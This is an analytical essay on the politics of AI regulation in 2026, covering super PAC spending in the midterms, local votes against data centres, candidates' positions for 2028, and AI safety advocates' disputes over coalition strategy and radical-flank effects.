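| Leading the Future | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th district |
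| Public First | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation, and candidates who refuse AI industry money | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | A Democratic Party that stands up to the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |

The supporters of regulation spent more than the industry's allies. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by AI super PACs up to 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million from the Leading the Future side. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million, but that figure covers what AI companies, executives and investors gave, including to groups that do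 not disclose their donors. Not all of that money went on the midterms, and Leading the Future, for example, finished with more than $20 million unspent.

Anthropic's money helped AI safety advocates compete, but it also made them easier to attack. David Sacks had already accused the company of seeking rules that would hurt its smaller competitors, and critics could now make the same charge about its donations. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements largely avoided AI. A candidate's victory after such a campaign is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety policy.

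### Winners and losers in a Democratic year

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Candidates the network backed also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

Public First's results differed by party. The winning Democrats it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored an AI law in Colorado. Four Republicans it backed lost in Texas, Florida and Alabama, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. Gage concludes that Public First's strategy of backing Republicans did not succeed in 2026.

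Those Republicans' losses don't show that supporting AI safety hurt them, because most Republicans in close races lose in a year this good for Democrats, whatever they think about AI. On the morning after the election, Democrats looked likely to win as many as 261 of the 435 House seats, according to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. They had also won Senate seats in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so party label, rather than the network's position on AI, predicted the result there.

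Some of Public First's spending also achieved its aim before November. According to White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, the network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama. He won the nomination but lost the general election. The general-election losses still hurt AI safety advocates because they left fewer sympathetic Republicans in Congress.

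The two newer groups' perfect record is just as hard to interpret. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven defeats involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave. The tenth candidate was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. A swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but it is only one race. A better test would be whether the targeted Republicans lost more ground than similar Republicans whom the groups did not target.

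Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, tried to tie AI regulation to one party. It bought an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost, but it spent only $81,000 on the race, too little for the result to show whether such a message would work.

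### Did AI decide votes?

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, however, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

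A September poll supports Hashim. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last when 1,502 registered voters said which of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for an organisation that campaigns on AI and would presumably have preferred a higher ranking.

The two polls conflict less than they seem to. People often call an issue important when asked about it alone, but rank it low when asked to compare it with prices or health care. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it included people whose main worry was their electricity bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI mattered indirectly, through voters' concerns about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich. Such an issue can help a party win without making clear which policies voters want it to enact.

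### The primary in New York's 12th district

The June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat is more informative than most of November's results, because party labels cannot explain the outcome when all the candidates belong to the same party. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Fortune (2026) described the primary as the only race up to then in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other.

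Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The industry's allies had defeated a legislator they particularly disliked, and other politicians may have noticed that writing a safety law could hurt them politically. But Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the seat went to another candidate who favoured regulation. The attacks may also have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin is an ally, and Public First's larger spending could also explain Bores's rise in the polls.

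The race suggests that AI safety has become a normal position for an ambitious Democrat in a place like Manhattan. Carmines and Stimson would expect sorting to begin this way, with one party's politicians converging on a position before their voters demand it. The parties will then divide only if Republicans move in the other direction.

### Data centres as a possible ally

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, was the most successful form of AI politics in November. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and went against the industry in all but one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio towns banned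 data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

Other reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Hashim wrote on the morning after the election that over 30 measures to restrict data centres had passed. That count leaves out places where voters restricted them by voting no, as some in Illinois did when they rejected questions that favoured data centres. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) deals with this by sorting every measure into a "restrict" side and an "allow" side, whatever a yes vote means. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts towns instead of measures.

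Democrats alone are unlikely to have passed the restrictions, because Defiance, Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky are all in counties that Trump won easily in 2024. Ballots are secret, so the results do not show how many Republicans supported the restrictions. Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Trump won about 55% of Ohio's vote in 2024, so even if everyone who voted for someone else favoured the ban, nearly half of his voters would have to favour it too for support to reach 71%. This is a rough estimate, because the poll's respondents were not exactly the people who voted in 2024.

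These voters had heard a party cue and apparently ignored it. Trump had said that communities that reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Tappin and McKay found in experiments that information about a policy weakens party cues, which may explain the voters' response. Someone who lives near a proposed data centre may already know a lot about how it would affect power bills, water and noise.

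Opponents of data centres are a large group of potential allies for AI safety advocates in both parties, but their aims are different. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' concerns. Mahoney describes anger about utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. A company could satisfy many of these people by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, but neither would make its AI models safer.

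The two causes overlap most if local opposition slows AI development as a whole. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Advocates who want a slowdown would welcome that, but those who mainly want testing and audits would gain little and might lose the support of people who see data centres as a source of jobs and tax revenue.

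### Both parties look to 2028

On 1 December 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, released a seven-part series called "2028: The AI Election". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, had used almost the same title the day after the midterms. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) called AI the "number-one issue" of the next presidential race, though it had ranked last of 13 issues in September. Both Transformer and Lehane have an interest in AI being seen as important.

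The series includes a Republican essay, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, and a Democratic one, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). In the Democratic essay, Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, argues that candidates who promised rules on AI won. She blames Republicans for trying to override state laws, but she also wants to turn an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" into law. Her updated bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause dangerous models. She has a practical reason to keep Republicans involved, since Hashim expected Democrats to finish with about 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need.

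Other Democrats want the party to claim AI as its issue. In November, Tomorrow Together announced a research project, with an initial $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty told the Associated Press that AI had been a "jump ball" at the start of the campaign but that Democrats now had the lead. An AP-NORC poll taken five weeks before the election showed a two-point Democratic lead, within the margin of error. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters in both parties embrace regulation. If he is right, making regulation a Democratic cause could endanger the Republican support that makes it popular.

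Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI too, because so many different kinds of Democrats won. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Gavin Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a weaker one.

Republicans are divided as well. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) profiles three possible Republican candidates and five Democrats. Vice President JD Vance has warned since early 2025 that heavy regulation could give China the advantage. When AI executives called for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse" for large companies that wanted to shut out smaller ones. He also distrusts Silicon Valley's power. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who is widely believed to be preparing to run, has distanced himself from Trump's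 support for the industry.

If Vance and DeSantis competed for the nomination, Republican voters would hear two different positions on AI from their own party. On climate change, Republicans who favoured action were losing primaries by 2010, and the party's voters heard mostly one message. If Vance won the nomination and ran against a Democrat who had promised strict AI rules, many Republicans would hear for the first time that opposing those rules was their party's position.

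## The dispute among AI safety advocates over which allies to seek

While both parties prepare to fight over AI in 2028, AI safety advocates still disagree about whose help they want. Some would avoid a mass movement and rely on experts and small, specialised groups. Others want a popular coalition built on worries about jobs, children and data centres. A third group wants a campaign about AI alone, with champions in both parties, and a fourth wants an open alliance with the left. Each plan depends on claims about how voters and politicians react, and the events of 2026 tested several of those claims.

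### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Ten months before he criticised the coalition against preemption, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that advocates should not try to create a popular movement. He doubted that many people would march about losing control of AI, so he expected organisers to recruit people who worried about jobs, inequality or the environment. These more popular causes would then take over the movement.

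Leicht also thought a movement could not change its demands fast enough. A campaign to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have had nothing workable to ask for by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can count deaths, but AI campaigners cannot see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

His other objections concerned credibility. He argued that senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the public's opposition was spontaneous. If donors had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. Protests also get more press coverage than policy research, so opponents could blame experts for whatever protesters did, especially if the same donors funded both.

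Leicht preferred narrow groups that could credibly speak for one constituency. His model was Encode, which had used its standing as a youth organisation to campaign on AI-generated child abuse images. Similar groups could speak for workers or artists. He told a reader that he did not mind people getting involved but objected to "building and incubating this popular engagement strategically".

### Do radicals discredit moderates?

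Researchers have studied guilt by association more than the other objections, though in other movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics and demands varied at random, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the second, on climate, it damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

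The comparison with the radicals slightly raised support for the moderates, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the second. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical tactics reduced support for the radicals themselves by far more, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the first experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted to the radicals in much the same way.

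Radical demands had a different effect from radical tactics. When the first animal rights group wanted to end all use of animals for food, it lost almost two points of support, but support for the moderates did not change significantly. This result may be the most relevant to AI, because groups such as PauseAI protest peacefully for a radical demand, a halt to the development of the most powerful models. If the result also holds for AI, PauseAI will have little effect on support for more moderate groups.

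Leicht, who knew of this kind of research, argued that moderates benefit from radicals only when the public can tell the two apart, and that shared funders would make this difficult for AI safety groups. Simpson and colleagues agree that the effect could reverse if opponents persuaded people that the two groups were one. *They're going too far* offers support from a preregistered Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, in which a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals only when it distanced itself from their actions.

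Other experiments have been less encouraging for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a French experiment with 8,001 people, by far the largest of these studies. Blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure did not help a more moderate group, and it lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that radicals helped moderates in a British experiment on university catering (485 people) but lowered support for themselves in an American one on fracking (455 people).

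There is also evidence that a cause can keep public support even when its radical activists are unpopular. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but not from climate action. Joly similarly found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their minds about the protesters' goals.

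Outside experiments, the effect seems to depend on the audience's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared the moderate group Fridays for Future with Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% on left-leaning sites and fell by 5% on right-leaning ones, but the moderate group made no lasting gain on either.

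People who comment on news sites are unusually opinionated, and these figures are odds, not shares of the public. But if Americans reacted to AI protests the same way, disruptive tactics could speed up partisan sorting even without changing average support.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

AI safety advocates faced a harsher test of guilt by association in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he reportedly carried a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server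 over the previous couple of years.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the field also quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside the field cheered it.

The Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman over his violent language, a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. In podcast clips, Sherman had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. If the Austrian result applies to AI, both organisations were right to distance themselves.

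Radicals can help or hurt moderates, but harm "seems more likely" when they use violence, according to a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. So far there is little sign that the attack on Altman's home has hurt moderates. Less than two months after the attack, members of both parties published the Trahan–Obernolte draft, which includes rules on loss of control, and the stronger FRONTIER Act followed in July. In September, majorities of both parties' voters thought AI was developing too fast.

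The attack may still have hurt AI's critics. Anthropic announced Mythos the same month, and that model's hacking ability probably did more to make legislators worry about AI than the attack did to turn them against the critics.

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction without first building a coalition that could turn their anger into political action. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect. But the suspect had apparently already found a group that offered lawful ways to act. A larger movement might give more people something useful to do, but it would also reach more people who might turn violent.

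### A coalition built on everyday worries

The article mainly proposes that advocates start with people's existing worries about jobs, surveillance, deepfakes, children and data centres. It treats fear of losing control of AI as a natural extension of the fear that a few billionaires are taking control of everyone's lives. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says that AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power" unless it allies with large constituencies. The article also says that the AI safety field largely lacks the people AI already affects most, such as women targeted by deepfakes and graduates who cannot find work.

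There is good evidence that talk of extinction does not draw crowds. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, a research foundation, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On its index of their willingness to act afterward, environmental damage scored 100 and extinction scored 14.

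Although AI ranks low among the public's concerns, most American adults in both parties want it kept under human control. Advocates may therefore already have public support for their own demands, even if they need to take up other groups' causes to draw large protests.

It is much less certain that people who join over jobs or data centres will later support rules against catastrophic risk. Many members of the alliance against preemption preferred keeping their state laws to getting federal safety rules. The experiments on bundling suggest that jobs and wages would attract more voters than social justice measures.

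McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and organised constituencies will shape what it passes. Leicht told Transformer that he has no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. Some advocates of a popular movement also argue that moderation has not worked. SB 1047 was a fairly modest bill, and AI companies fought it as hard as they might have fought a strict one. This is a fair criticism of relying on the companies' goodwill, but SB 1047 also had a broad alliance behind it, which was not enough to get it enacted either.

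### One cause and two parties

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* gives nearly the opposite advice, arguing that AI safety advocates should not air their opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. It compares advocates who do so to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth but posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether she believed her own warning.

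This single-issue strategy still requires political engagement, because advocates cannot ask for licensing, export controls or treaties without it. The essay proposes three rules. AI safety organisations should take no position on other issues and endorse no candidates, except perhaps because of their positions on AI. The more public a person's role, the more they should keep other causes to themselves. And advocates should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

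The essay's main evidence is climate change, where it attributes the partisan divide partly to industry campaigns and partly to activists who "weighed in on every cause du jour imaginable". The dates fit the first explanation better. Republican support for environmental spending was already falling in the 1990s, but the Sierra Club did not back citizenship for undocumented immigrants until 2013, and the Green New Deal appeared in 2019. Taking on other causes may have deepened the split, but these two examples came too late to have started it.

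The bundling experiments also do not directly support the asteroid argument, since they tested combined policies, not whether a scientist's opinions on zoning make people doubt the scientist. One reader's counterexample was Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner who posts about almost everything and still leaves no doubt that he considers climate change a grave threat. The essay's writer replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating badly.

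The rules are also hard to apply to alliances, even for a group that says nothing about issues such as immigration. In May 2026 Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter against preemption that defended state laws on deepfakes and children's apps. Defending those laws could count as taking up a second cause, or as a necessary step, since the same federal bill would have overridden California's and New York's frontier safety laws.

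Seeking Republican allies makes sense, since a few Republicans made the 2025 victory possible and one co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. But climate campaigners found that individual Republican allies were of limited use when the rest of the party ignored or punished them. Another reader of the essay expected AI to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon's quarrel over China fits that prediction well.

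### Joining the left

Other readers of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* wanted advocates to stop courting the right. One argued that the left already distrusts AI companies and wants to restrain them, while appeals to "beat China" mainly promote an arms race. On this view, advocates who avoided the left never learned its suspicion of commercial motives, and many took jobs at AI companies that then raced one another. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US drew a similar lesson from the climate movement in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*: "we shouldn’t trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative".

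The same commenter had another reason, unrelated to winning votes. They expected AI to kill everyone most probably by first giving a few people dictatorial power and then turning into something worse. If so, laws that restrict advanced AI to a few powerful companies or governments could increase the danger, and the left's concern with concentrated power would be part of AI safety. Conservatives can share this concern, though, as Bannon's attacks on technology companies show.

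The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work. Allies who believe this would disagree with safety advocates about the basic premise and have little reason to prepare for machines that could overpower humanity. The essayist added that Republicans held power and would keep at least some of it until 2028, regardless of the midterms.

The first part of this reply had become less convincing by December 2026, at least as applied to politicians. Sanders and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus planned a bill to ban superintelligence, and Michigan elected a senator who also wants a ban. These politicians' views do not show what left-wing writers and activists believe. Three-quarters of Democrats could also think AI is developing too fast without thinking it is powerful.

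The second part still holds. Democrats won Congress, but they will probably need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. An open alliance with the left might make Republican votes harder to get. It could win laws in Democratic states, as California and New York have shown, but it could not pass a federal law by itself.

### Leicht's forecasts in December 2026

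The large AI safety movement that Leicht feared has not appeared, so several of his forecasts remain untested. He described the effort to build one as well funded, but PauseAI had money only until October, according to a reader's comment on its June 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. Opponents of data centres won the biggest popular victories that November, and they mostly had concerns other than AI safety.

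His forecast that other causes would take over has been partly right. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human declaration, for example, covers much more than catastrophic risk. PauseAI tries to prevent this drift by organising around a pause, because "a movement needs one clear, defensible demand". Even so, one reader said its British campaigners seemed to focus much less on extinction. But the main federal bill that AI safety groups have influenced, the FRONTIER Act, is still about catastrophic risk.

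The demand for a pause has held up better than Leicht expected. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Meanwhile, lawmakers have revised the technical details without a popular movement stopping them. For example, they have used a company's revenue as well as computing operations to decide which developers a law covers.

As Leicht predicted, opponents alleged hidden sponsorship. Transformer reported that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" and complained of "unaccountable dark money". Yet candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026, so the charge did not persuade politicians that public concern was fake.

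By 2026 narrow groups for children, workers and artists were among the strongest opponents of preemption, much as Leicht had recommended in his own alternative. He then criticised them for refusing to trade state laws for federal safety rules. His advice reduced the risk of takeover, because a group that speaks for bereaved parents or composers is unlikely to forget its purpose. For the same reason, such a group cannot easily give up a law that protects the people it represents, which made bargaining harder.

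### Which disagreements depend on time

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check within months. They could survey left-wing voters on whether they think AI is powerful, and opponents of data centres on whether they also want outside audits of AI models. They could also test experimentally whether learning about violence by an opponent of AI makes people less willing to support a moderate AI safety group.

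Some of the disagreement depends on when advocates expect dangerous AI to arrive. Someone who expects it before January 2029 needs a law or an executive order that Trump will sign, so Republican help is essential and a party split in the 2030s hardly matters. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses this kind of short forecast to argue for outreach to Republicans. Someone who expects another twenty years has more time to build a coalition and turn down weak deals, but also more reason to fear that AI safety will become associated with one party. The partisan gap on climate change, for example, grew over decades.

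A short deadline does not settle whether to build a mass movement. Critics say there is too little time for one to become powerful, while PauseAI replies that it has already done a meaningful share of the work with very little money. The deadline matters more in deciding whether to accept a federal deal now or wait for a better one. Opponents of the June 2026 draft got a stronger bill within seven weeks, but Congress had not passed it by December.

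One objection to Leicht's advice is moral, so evidence and deadlines would not resolve it. A reader who replied to Leicht thought it was wrong for a small group in San Francisco to decide who should know and talk about the greatest risk to their families. Anyone who agrees would want to tell the public even if doing so made a good law less likely.
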